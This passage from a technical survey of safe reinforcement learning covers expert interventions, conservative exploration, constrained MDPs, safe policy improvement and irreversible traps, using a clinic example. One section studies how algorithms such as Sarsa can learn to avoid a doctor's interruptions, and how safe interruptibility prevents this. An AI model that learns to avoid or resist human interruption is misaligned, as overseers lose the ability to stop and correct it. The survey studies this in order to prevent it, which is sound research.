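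The method depends on the expert stepping in at the right time. In simulation, the expert stepped in with 95% probability when its own action was clearly better than the agent's, and with 5% probability otherwise. On a walking task, an expert that scored only about 20, where 100 is the reference level, trained an agent that scored 103. When the same expert stepped in at random, the agent scored 19. An expert that scored about 110 did almost as well with random timing, presumably because its corrections were good demonstrations. With a real robot arm and a human operator, the agent learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and reached 100% success. It unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

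The timing of interventions also matters in theory. Luo and colleagues model the expert as having one policy for acting and another for judging the agent. They prove that the agent's shortfall is at most the smaller of the two policies' shortfalls, plus a term that grows with the size of the mistakes the expert lets pass. So if a doctor steps in whenever the certificate is large, an agent trained this way learns to avoid treatments it has rarely tried, whether or not they are bad.

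Stopping an agent can distort what it learns, even without a penalty. Suppose treatment takes two visits. If the agent starts with plan X, the best second step cures 80% of patients, but nine times out of ten a doctor replaces it with one that cures 50%. Plan Y cures 60%, and no doctor interferes. Sarsa, a common learning algorithm, values a first step by what actually happens next, so it rates X at about 0.53 and learns to prefer Y, in effect avoiding the doctor. Q-learning values a first step by the best available second step, so it rates X at 0.80 and keeps choosing it.

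Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, formalized this difference. They call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, being interrupted doesn't teach it to prevent or seek further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change. Even an ideal agent that no computer could run can have it in deterministic computable environments.

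The result holds only if the agent keeps exploring and people do not interrupt it all the time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, explains that the agent must learn the policy that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again, and it needs both conditions to do so. The probability that an interruption takes effect may approach 1 over time but must stay below it. The certificate deadlock would return if the doctor replaced the second step of plan X every time, because even Q-learning would never learn that the plan cures 80%.

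Safe interruptibility aims to keep interruptions from influencing what the agent learns, while RLIF uses them as its only reward. Which is better depends on why the person stepped in. If a doctor stops treatment A because it damages kidneys and the reward counts only cures, a safely interruptible agent still learns that A is best, and gives it to everyone once the doctor leaves. If she stops A because the pharmacy has run out, an agent that treats the interruption as a penalty learns to avoid a good treatment. The interruption looks the same to the agent in both cases, so somebody has to tell it the reason.

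## Never much worse than a known policy

Instead of relying on a person to step in, a clinic can build a limit on losses into the learning algorithm. The limit compares the agent with a baseline policy, here the standard treatment, whose return the clinic already knows. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the idea with a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue. Their conservative constraint requires that

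V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · V₀ for every t,

where V(πⱼ) is the return of the policy used in episode j, V₀ is the return of the baseline, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may lose. The constraint applies after every episode, so the agent may not run up a large loss early and make it good later. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the agent knows the returns of new policies only through confidence intervals.

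### Saving up before exploring

The budget is the left side of the constraint minus the right. If α = 0.1, the clinic's floor is 0.54 cures per patient. Each patient on the standard treatment adds 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 to the budget. An untried treatment might cure nobody, so the first patient to receive one could reduce the budget by 0.54. The clinic must therefore give the standard treatment to nine patients before the first trial.

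Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks a treatment as an optimistic agent would. It then calculates the budget after that choice, crediting each new treatment with only the lower end of its interval. If the budget would be zero or more, the patient receives the chosen treatment; otherwise, the patient receives the standard one. When new data raise the lower end of a treatment's interval, the credit for earlier patients who received it rises too.

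Suppose the clinic tests only A, uses the simple interval, and observes an average near 0.75. The lower end of A's interval stays at 0 for the first three patients, so the clinic needs 36 standard patients to try A on the first four. It needs only five more for the rest of the trial. With 41 patients on the standard treatment, the clinic cures about six fewer people than if it had given everyone A. After 42 patients on A, the lower end passes 0.54, and A meets the requirement on its own. After 200, its guaranteed surplus is about 23 cures, enough to try B on 42 patients even if B cured none of them.

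This avoids the certificate deadlock, because the budget grows with every patient given the standard treatment until it is large enough to allow a trial. Wu and colleagues note that the agent could also fall back on whichever treatment has the highest lower end, instead of always using the standard one. After about 82 patients, that would be A. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the budget check and the choice of action can improve performance significantly.

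### Why the floor must lie below the baseline

If α were 0, standard patients would add nothing to the budget, and the agent could never try a treatment that might be worse. A tiny α is almost as restrictive. With α = 0.001, the clinic would need 999 standard patients before the first trial.

A floor on the number of actual cures is impossible for a different reason. With probability 0.4, the standard treatment fails on the first patient, leaving a total of 0, which is below 0.54. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even the optimal policy can break such a floor through bad luck. To allow for luck, they would have to add slack of order √t, which loosens the floor over time, so the constraint applies to expected rewards instead.

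*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) guarantees a floor on the reward actually received, but it assumes the baseline gives a known, constant reward. A savings account with a fixed interest rate would meet that condition, but a treatment that cures 60% of patients would not, because its result varies from patient to patient.

### When earlier choices affect the baseline

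In a task that never restarts, a past experiment can reduce what the baseline earns later. Suppose a doctor treats a patient with a chronic disease every month, and the baseline is the standard treatment, which would earn 0.60 a month if the doctor used it from the start. An experimental drug weakens the patient, and the standard treatment then earns only 0.50 a month. With a floor of 0.54, going back to the standard treatment reduces the budget by 0.04 a month instead of adding 0.06.

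Garcelon and colleagues conclude that the agent has to be especially careful about leaving the baseline in such tasks. Their analysis also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from any other, which rules out permanent damage.

If the task consists of episodes that all start from the same state, the constraint has the same form as for the clinic. The remaining difficulty is finding a lower limit on the return of a policy that has many steps and that the agent may never have run. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for this case, CUCBVI, keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It picks the policy with the highest return under any of these models, then calculates the lowest return under these models for that policy and for each earlier one. If the sum of the lowest returns meets the floor, the agent runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline, which still provides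 data about the transition probabilities.

### The price of a floor

While the agent accumulates allowed loss, it misses the gains of a better policy. Let κ = αV₀ be the loss the constraint allows per episode, and let D₀ be the baseline's optimality gap. In the clinic, κ is 0.06 and D₀ is 0.15.

A simple algorithm, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, starts by saving enough to cover all the regret that exploration could cause over the whole run. Suppose exploring on n patients causes regret of at most √(3n). For 1,000 patients this is about 55 cures, so BudgetFirst gives the standard treatment to the first 913. It loses 137 cures that way, nearly as many as the 150 it would lose by never exploring.

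Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, show that much smaller savings are enough. Suppose the regret of t exploratory episodes is at most C√t. Regret measures the distance from the best policy, and the floor lies D₀ + κ below the best return in each episode. The total shortfall below the floor is therefore at most

C√t − (D₀ + κ)t.

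The first term grows ever more slowly while the second grows steadily, so the difference peaks at C²/(4(D₀ + κ)) and then falls. The agent only has to save enough to cover the peak. In the clinic, with C² = 3, the peak is 3.6 cures after about 17 exploratory patients, and the savings from 60 standard patients cover it. After 68 exploratory patients, exploration as a whole has earned at least the floor. The required savings are the same whether the clinic treats a thousand patients or a million.

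| α | Saved per standard patient | Standard patients first under BudgetFirst, for a run of 1,000 | Standard patients first when saving for the peak | Cures lost while saving for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 457 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 913 | 60 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | All 1,000 | 139 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | All 1,000 | 802 | 120 |

In general, the agent plays the baseline C²/(4κ(κ + D₀)) times and loses D₀ each time. For finite Markov decision processes C² is of order H³SA, so the extra regret is of order

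H³SA·D₀ / (κ(κ + D₀)).

Yang and colleagues prove that no conservative algorithm can do better on every problem. For any such algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret over K episodes is at least of order √(H³SAK) or this extra term, whichever is larger. Playing the baseline often enough to cover the peak adds the extra term to the agent's regret. If the agent plays the baseline less often, then on some problem it will use up the margin it has built up when it reaches the peak, and break the constraint.

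The constant can still be large. Suppose that in the small problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, the baseline earns 3, the best policy earns 3.5, and α = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent plays the baseline about 15,600 times, which adds about 7,800 to its regret. Ordinary regret exceeds that only after about 16,000 episodes. In the bound that Garcelon and colleagues proved for their algorithm, the extra term is SH² times as large, or 250 times here.

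Yang and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Budget-Exploration, runs the baseline first and then explores freely, but it needs to know D₀ to decide when to switch. A second version uses lower confidence bounds instead, and its regret is of the same order. If an opponent can choose the rewards of the new actions, Wu and colleagues' bound on the extra regret is larger, proportional to 1/κ² instead of 1/κ, though they do not know whether this is unavoidable.

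They also prove that checking the floor only at the end of the run would not reduce the extra loss the floor can cause in the worst case. In their simulations, however, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end did very well, because it could explore early. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB started more slowly but eventually performed nearly as well as an unconstrained optimistic agent.

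### A floor for every episode

A cumulative floor allows very bad episodes as long as earlier rewards have put the agent far enough above the floor. In the small problem with a baseline return of 3, the agent can run one episode with an expected reward of zero after nine baseline episodes. Gains from A can also offset losses from B, as in the earlier comparison with the baseline. After 1,000 patients on A, the agent could give B to 875 patients in a row without breaking the constraint.

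Pooling losses makes sense for a company's revenue, because last month's surplus can pay this month's bills, but curing one patient doesn't make up for a bad outcome in another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, give the example of a robot that has to avoid damage every time it practises walking. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every episode has a return of at least V₀ − κ.

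Under this rule, the agent can't use earlier gains to offset later losses, so the StepMix algorithm mixes the baseline with the optimistic policy. At each step it picks one policy's action at random, with probabilities that keep the guaranteed return from falling below the floor. In the clinic, if the optimistic treatment, A, is untried and might cure nobody, it can be chosen at most 10% of the time, since using the baseline the other 90% guarantees a cure rate of 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is the floor. After A cures seven of ten patients, the lower end of its simple interval is 0.27, and its share can rise to 18%. After 72 cures in 100, its share can rise to 100%.

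At first, StepMix gives an untried treatment to one patient in ten on average, as the cumulative budget does, but every patient faces the same 10% chance. The floor holds for each patient's expected outcome before the random draw, but the draw can still assign a patient to B.

StepMix has an extra regret of order H³SA·D₀/κ². This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1 + D₀/κ, which Li, Huang and colleagues describe as a small constant. In the clinic, this factor is 3.5 with α = 0.1 but 26 with α = 0.01. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further by requiring performance at every step of every episode to be close to that of the best policy known so far. Under certain assumptions about the task, the extra regret from this requirement also doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

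### Improving a policy from past records

If experiments are too dangerous or too slow, the clinic can use its existing records to look for a better policy. Safe policy improvement means finding a policy whose return, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no more than a small amount ζ below the baseline's. The agent doesn't explore, and the clinic receives the new policy only when the calculation is finished.

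One approach is high-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which uses importance sampling to put a lower limit on the new policy's return. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have made more likely. Suppose the new policy always gives A, but the doctors in the records gave A at only 10% of visits. A tenth of the records are useful if treatment takes one visit, but only one in 100,000 follows the new policy throughout if it takes five. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

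Their own method, SPIBB, changes the baseline only where the records are plentiful. It works as follows:

1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state.
2. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. It moves the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best in a model estimated from the data.

Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the standard treatment to 800 of 1,000 past patients, A to 150 and B to 50. With N = 100, SPIBB keeps giving B to 5% of patients and gives A to the other 95%, which raises the return from 0.61 to 0.73. The rule can be too cautious, because 50 patients with a cure rate near 30% are enough to show that B is worse than the standard treatment. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. This variant did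 better in most of their experiments, but they have no safety proof for it. Neither version can discover a treatment that the doctors never gave.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated a dataset and trained a policy on it 100,000 times, then averaged the returns of the worst 1% of policies. Ordinary learning from the same data improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies did far worse than the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, so one lucky result could make a bad action look excellent. With N = 20, SPIBB's worst policies were safe, and SPIBB came close to the best return on large datasets.

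The proof does not explain this success. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence on this grid, the formula requires about 8 million records of each action in each state. With N = 20, the main term of the bound on the loss is about 128, which makes the bound vacuous because no policy can lose more than 1.

A version of SPIBB for neural networks has to estimate how often similar situations appear in its records, because exactly the same situation rarely appears twice. In 300 runs on a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep learning from records produced policies that did worse than the baseline on average. The neural version of SPIBB improved the average, and with N of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of runs.

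Later methods try to make better use of the data. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) combine records from different situations known to share the same probabilities. If a machine part fails equally often in ten configurations, every failure counts as evidence about all ten. They also remove actions that the best policy can never need. These steps reduced the amount of data required on their benchmarks by several orders of magnitude, but they require knowing the shared structure beforehand.

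A policy that is guaranteed to be not much worse than an unsafe baseline may also be unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield, which blocks dangerous actions while the algorithm computes the new policy. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The algorithm uses the recorded data to calculate an interval for each transition probability. It then assumes the worst case within those intervals and blocks an action if, even with the safest choices afterwards, the chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one would be too low.

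In most cases on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. But it accounts only for the risk from the current state onwards. Five successive actions that each carry a 5% risk could all pass a 95% threshold, even though their combined risk is 23%.

*SNPL* (2025) instead checks several measures of performance at once. If no candidate policy passes every check with high probability, the method returns the baseline.

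### Larger problems and neural networks

CUCBVI has to consider every model that fits the data, which is practical only for small or specially structured problems. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, check the floor without such models. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, stores all past episodes and uses importance sampling to estimate what a different policy would have earned. It limits very large weights so that a few unusual episodes can't dominate the estimate. It proposes the policy with the highest optimistic estimate and runs it only if the pessimistic estimates for the new policy and all those used so far add up to at least the floor. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

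Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST stays at or above the floor with high probability, even when states and actions are continuous. The extra regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough that episodes from some of them are informative about the others. This is a strong condition for long tasks, for the same reason that few records were useful in the five-visit example. Finding the policy with the highest optimistic estimate may still be difficult.

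For deep reinforcement learning, the COPTIMIST paper proposes a general scheme, supported by experiments, in which any method for evaluating one policy with data from others can perform the check. The proof for COPTIMIST doesn't cover a neural network if the evaluation method gives estimates without a valid error bound.

### What the baseline has to provide

A conservative agent needs a baseline that people already trust. They don't have to know its exact return, because the agent can estimate it as it learns, and Wu and colleagues obtain a regret bound of the same order in that case. But a poor baseline gives a low floor and can also increase the loss needed to explore. If the clinic's usual treatment cured only 30% of patients, the floor with α = 0.1 would be 27%. Building up enough margin for the peak would lose about 23 cures instead of 9, because each patient on the baseline would mean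 an expected loss of 0.45 cures.

The floor covers only what the reward measures, so if the reward counts only cures, kidney damage from A does not reduce the budget.

The floor also does not limit how much worse the agent does than the best policy. An agent that gives everyone the standard treatment satisfies the constraint for any α, even 0, whether the best available treatment cures 61% of patients or 95%.

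## Limits on harm measured apart from reward

Since a floor on cures does not protect patients from kidney damage, the clinic needs a separate limit on injuries. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for a kidney injury, or 1 for each collision between a robot and an obstacle. The task is to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

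where J_r(π) is the policy's return, J_c(π) is the expected sum of its costs in an episode, and d is the limit.

Someone has to choose the limit d. If they set it at 0.05, the best permitted policy is a half-and-half mix of A and the standard treatment, given the earlier injury rates of one in ten under A and none under the other treatments.

Because J_c is an average, the limit permits some harm. Over 1,000 patients, the best permitted policy injures about 50. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, researchers commonly allow a total cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot counted as safe may still hit things. Since costs are never negative, only a limit of zero rules out all harm.

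### Safe at the end or safe throughout

An algorithm can end with a safe policy and still do a lot of harm while learning it. If the agent gives A to the first 500 patients and then switches to the half-and-half policy, its final policy meets the limit. But about 50 of those 500 patients suffer an injury, and the limit allows only 25. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists several algorithms with proven bounds for finite constrained problems, including one by Müller and colleagues (2024). According to the paper, none of these ensures safety during learning.

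Adding up the violations can hide such harm. Suppose the cost is the dose of a drug and the limit is 20 milligrams. One patient receives 25 and the next receives 15. The violations are +5 and −5, so they sum to zero, but the second patient's low dose does nothing for the first. A stricter measure counts only the excesses:

V(K) = max(0, J_c(π₁) − d) + … + max(0, J_c(π_K) − d).

For the two doses, this gives 5.

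This kind of cancellation can easily arise in practice. Primal-dual methods, a common way to solve constrained problems, subtract a penalty of c points per injury from the reward. They raise c while injuries are above the limit and lower it while injuries are below. Once c reaches 1.5, A and the standard treatment are equally good, and the agent keeps switching between them. The summed violation stays near zero, but half the patients face a 10% risk of injury, and V grows by 25 for every 1,000 patients.

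The half-and-half policy also injures about 50 patients in 1,000, but its V is zero because every patient faces the same 5% risk before the random draw. In the clinic, then, the stricter measure limits the risk to each patient but not the number of injuries. The measure matters more for the drug, where harm may begin only above the limit.

If the bound on V grows more slowly than K, the average excess per episode shrinks, but the excess in a single episode can still be large, just as a regret bound allows a large gap in one episode. The strongest guarantee is that V stays at zero, which means every episode meets the limit.

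### Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

To keep V at zero from the first episode, the agent needs a policy it already knows to be safe by some margin, which in the clinic is the standard treatment. As with StepMix, the agent first has to assume the worst about A, here that it injures everyone, so it can give A to at most 5% of patients at random. The permitted share is 0.05 divided by the upper end of the confidence interval for A's injury rate, so it rises as that upper end falls.

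The table uses the simple 95% interval and assumes that the observed injury rate stays near 10%.

| Patients given A so far | Total patients so far | Upper limit on A's injury rate | Permitted share for A | Gap to the best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.068 |
| 100 | About 710 | 0.24 | 21% | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | About 3,700 | 0.14 | 35% | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | About 25,400 | 0.11 | 44% | 0.009 |

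The agent is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about harm. It assumes the highest injury rate consistent with the data, and gives A as often as the limit allows at that rate in the hope of more cures. If the standard treatment itself injured 5% of patients, it would already reach the limit and the agent could never try A. The clinic also has to observe the injuries. If kidney damage appeared only after a year, the agent would count recent patients as unharmed and raise A's share too early.

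*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* credits Bura and colleagues (2022) with a method of this kind for small finite problems. ActSafe, the algorithm that As and colleagues propose, extends the principle to robots, whose states and actions vary continuously. The agent doesn't know how its actions change the robot's state, so it keeps every model that fits the data so far. In simplified form, it then does the following before each episode:

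1. It calculates each policy's expected cost under the worst of these models and keeps only the policies for which this cost is at most d.
2. Among these, it picks the policy that leads to the situations it is most uncertain about, using the most favourable model.
3. It runs that policy and discards the models that no longer fit.

After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and looks for the highest reward among the policies that pass the safety check. The initial exploration is necessary because the best policy may not pass the check at first, and an agent that looked only for reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

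As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the limit. The proof assumes a known safe starting policy, episodes that begin in the same state, random disturbances of a known form, and dynamics smooth enough for the agent to generalize from its data. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent can reach by extending its set of safe policies step by step. If only unsafe policies lie between that set and a better policy, the agent may never find the better one.

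The proof also requires a very large number of episodes. The formula for that number includes the factor T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the permitted gap. For 1,000 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, that factor is a trillion even if ε is 1,000, the largest possible return.

The experiments needed far less data. In one, ActSafe had ten episodes to explore a simulated pendulum without letting it swing faster than a set speed. A version without pessimism broke the limit, but ActSafe never did. This caution lowered its final reward.

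For harder tasks in Safety Gym, where the robot's only input is camera images, As and colleagues replaced the set of models with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. An untrained network can't predict what is safe, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps (4% of the run, or the equivalent of 200 full episodes) without having to stay within the limit. Afterwards it violated the limit much less than three earlier methods did, though it got slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. The designers set the degree of pessimism by hand, so the proof doesn't cover this version.

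A limit on harm can also make exploration more efficient. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, ActSafe explored for a million steps. A similar method without the limit needed 1.25 million because it explored a larger region.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old records. At each step, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes its proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. It adds this estimate to the cost so far in the episode. If the total reaches the limit d, the cautious policy acts instead. Suppose d is 25 and the cost so far is 10. Ignoring discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 12, but not one with 17.

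With SAILR, the designers have to choose the size of the agent's penalty when the backup takes over. SOOPER trains the agent in a learned model of the world and ends each simulated episode where the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40 and the agent can safely earn 60 by another route, it learns the other route. If it can't earn more than 40, it has no reason to avoid the cautious policy.

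During ActSafe's first stage, the agent ignores reward and may earn almost nothing. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertain situations to the ordinary reward, so the agent explores and works on the task at the same time. This makes it possible to prove a regret bound against the best policy within the limit, while every episode also meets the limit. After N episodes the regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

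where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows with N. The bound on average regret shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

The proof again requires resets between episodes. It also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy would cause no more expected harm than the best permitted policy. This assumption is strong because SOOPER may switch to the cautious policy in states that the cautious policy would never have reached on its own.

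In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy was trained on one version of the robot, and the agent then learned on another with different physical properties. Of the four methods tested, only SOOPER kept average harm within the limit throughout learning on every task. The other three were SAILR, a primal-dual method, and CRPO, another constrained method. Whenever one of them also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

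The designers also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The harm score for hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average harm score stayed within the limit.

Another test showed that a cautious policy can guide learning as well as protect it. The robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. With a backup that only braked, it stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than with a cautious policy trained on the larger goal. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes.

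### Learning what is safe from yes-or-no answers

ActSafe and SOOPER need a numerical measure of harm at each step, but a person may only be able to say whether an action is safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE for this case. SABRE asks its yes-or-no questions between episodes, so nobody has to watch the agent in real time. It can ask about any action in a state the agent has already visited, including actions the agent did not take.

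Suppose treatment A is safe for patients whose kidney function is above some unknown threshold on a scale from 0 to 100. A doctor has said that A is safe for a patient with a score of 80 and unsafe for one with a score of 20. Every threshold between 20 and 80 fits these answers, so the agent can't tell whether A is safe for scores in that range. Bennett and colleagues call this range the region of disagreement. When a patient with a score of 50 arrives, the agent gives the standard treatment and asks about A afterwards. If the doctor answers "safe", everyone with a score of 50 or more can receive A.

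In tasks with several steps, the agent has to seek out the uncertain states. SABRE temporarily replaces the ordinary reward with 1 for each visit to a state in the region of disagreement, and uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that collect this reward. It considers only policies that are safe under every rule that still fits the answers. The new answers make more policies available, and the process repeats as many times as the episode has steps. Then the agent optimizes the real reward. In Bennett and colleagues' test environment, the agent learns most about safety on a path that earns little, so it has to accept low rewards at first to learn quickly.

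SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training if the answers to its questions are correct, the true safety rule is among those it considers, and it starts with a safe policy. For a cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay still. The number of questions grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, but the bound on the number of episodes is very large. For the small problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, it is about 47 billion at ε = 0.5, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the safety rules. Without the safety requirement, the corresponding figure was 15,000.

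### Evidence that comes too late

These methods work only if the agent can learn enough while staying safe. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that sometimes it can't. In the paper's main example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round it chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. A worn device uses up u² units of a limited heat reserve and overheats when the reserve runs out, while a healthy device uses none. After each command, the controller receives a noisy sensor reading that averages u if the device is worn and 0 if it is healthy.

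Suppose the reserve is 100 units, the run lasts 10,000 rounds, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 10. A controller that knew the device was healthy would always choose 1 and earn 10,000 points. A controller that has to keep a worn device safe does best by choosing 0.1 in every round, which earns 1,000 points.

Saligrama uses "commitment" to mean the first action after which a worn device could no longer stay safe. Evidence that the device is healthy has to arrive before this action, because the action's own reading comes too late. Evidence and heat both grow with u², so small commands use little of the reserve but also provide little evidence. The readings before commitment provide at most 0.5 nats of evidence (a standard measure of how well data separate two hypotheses), however long the run.

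If the chance of overheating a worn device must be at most one in 100 million, Saligrama's theorem implies that the controller can commit in at most about 3.5% of runs with a healthy device. On average, it therefore loses at least 8,700 of the 9,000 points that separate the cautious controller from the informed one. If a 5% chance of overheating were acceptable, it could commit in up to about 38% of runs. A sensor with a tenth of the noise would provide up to 50 units of evidence, and the theorem would then impose no limit on a run of this length.

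The obstacle disappears if the agent can repeat a safe and informative experiment. In another of Saligrama's examples, full braking is safe and informative, and the controller's regret grows only like √(T log T) over T rounds. Resets help for the same reason. If the device cooled down completely every night, the agent could gather fresh evidence each day. Similarly, the clinic can run another small trial of A with every new patient.

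The theorem does not cover limits on total violations. Saligrama cites work on a class of bandit problems in which allowing a limited total of violations permits experiments that strict safety forbids, making learning nearly optimal. Guaranteeing zero violations may therefore be the wrong choice when violations are minor and the information is valuable.

### Reading both bounds together

Both bounds are needed because an agent can meet one and break the other. For example, an agent that gives A to everyone has no gap but breaks the limit on injuries, and a cleaning robot that never moves causes no harm but doesn't clean anything.

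The worst-case cost that ActSafe calculates before each episode is in effect a policy certificate for harm. A doctor could read it alongside the certificate for the gap. Suppose the agent has given A to 100 patients, with 72 cures and 10 injuries. By the simple intervals, the gap is at most 0.27 and the injury rate is between 0 and 0.24. That rate might be within the limit or far above it, so a sensible response is to keep A's share at 21% and collect more data.

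After 10,000 patients, with 7,500 cures and 1,000 injuries, the gap is at most 0.027 and the injury rate is between 0.086 and 0.114. The doctor now knows that A is close to the best treatment for cures and that giving it to everyone would break the limit. More data won't resolve that conflict, so the clinic has to keep restricting A or find a way to protect patients' kidneys. If the bound on harm were low and the bound on the gap large, only cures would be at stake, and the clinic could more readily let the agent keep exploring.

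The clinic also has to measure the gap in cure rate against the best policy within the harm limit. That policy's cure rate is 7.5 percentage points below A's, so if the clinic measured the gap against A, the certificate of an agent that respects the limit could never fall below 0.075, however much the agent learned. A doctor who stepped in whenever the certificate exceeded 0.05 would then have to keep stepping in forever because of a loss the clinic accepted when it set the limit.

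## Actions that cannot be undone, and asking for help

The clinic can recover from a bad choice because the choice doesn't affect the next patient. But if a doctor treats the same chronically ill patient every month, and a drug destroys the patient's kidneys in the first month, nothing the doctor prescribes later will restore them. Theorists call a situation a trap if an irreversible action leads into it and the agent can never regain good performance afterwards.

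### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent must choose between two drugs that nobody has tried. One cures the patient for good, the other causes permanent kidney failure, and the first dose determines the outcome. The reward is 1 for each healthy month and 0 otherwise. This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which shows why no learner can succeed here without further assumptions.

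The proof is short. In one possible world drug 1 is the cure, and in the other drug 2 is. Let p be the probability that the agent starts with drug 1. Before the first dose the agent has the same information in both worlds, so p is the same in both. Over the next T months the right choice earns T and the wrong one earns 0. The agent's expected loss is therefore

(1 − p)·T in the first world and p·T in the second.

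The two losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin loses T/2 on average in either world, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

A safe alternative reduces the loss only a little, and the loss still grows in proportion to T. Suppose the standard treatment keeps the patient healthy in 60% of months. An agent that always gives it loses 0.4T in both worlds. An agent cannot guarantee a smaller loss, because trying an unknown drug loses half of the remaining reward on average across the two worlds.

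As in Saligrama's examples, the obstacle would disappear if the agent could run a safe and informative experiment, such as a laboratory test on a few of the patient's cells that showed which drug was toxic.

### How ordinary bounds avoid traps

Most regret bounds hold only if the agent can recover from every mistake. In episodic tasks, the agent is reset after every H steps, so it loses at most H when it falls into a trap, and it can use what it learned there in the next episode.

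Other bounds require that the agent can get from any state to any other, which Garcelon and colleagues assume for tasks that never restart. These bounds usually grow with the time it takes to get between states, so they guarantee nothing when recovery takes as long as the whole run.

Some researchers change what counts as a loss by comparing the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that gave the wrong drug loses a full point every later month by the ordinary definition, but it has no regret in those months by this one, because every treatment earns the same once the kidneys have failed.

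Asymptotic optimality, a standard for agents in very general environments, also ignores past errors. It requires that an agent's expected return from its current situation approach the best return still obtainable from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent must try everything to meet this standard in every environment of a broad class.

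Suppose an agent has never opened a certain door. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has observed so far, the door leads to perfect reward forever, and an agent that never opened it would fall short of optimal behavior. To be asymptotically optimal in every possible world, the agent must therefore open the door at some point. It cannot tell that world from the real one beforehand, so it also opens the door in the real one.

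In the general result, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so an agent that can destroy itself will either do so or lose the ability to. The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, roughly that the agent does not come arbitrarily close to perfect reward in the real world. If it did, no untried action could offer anything better.

### Chances of survival multiply

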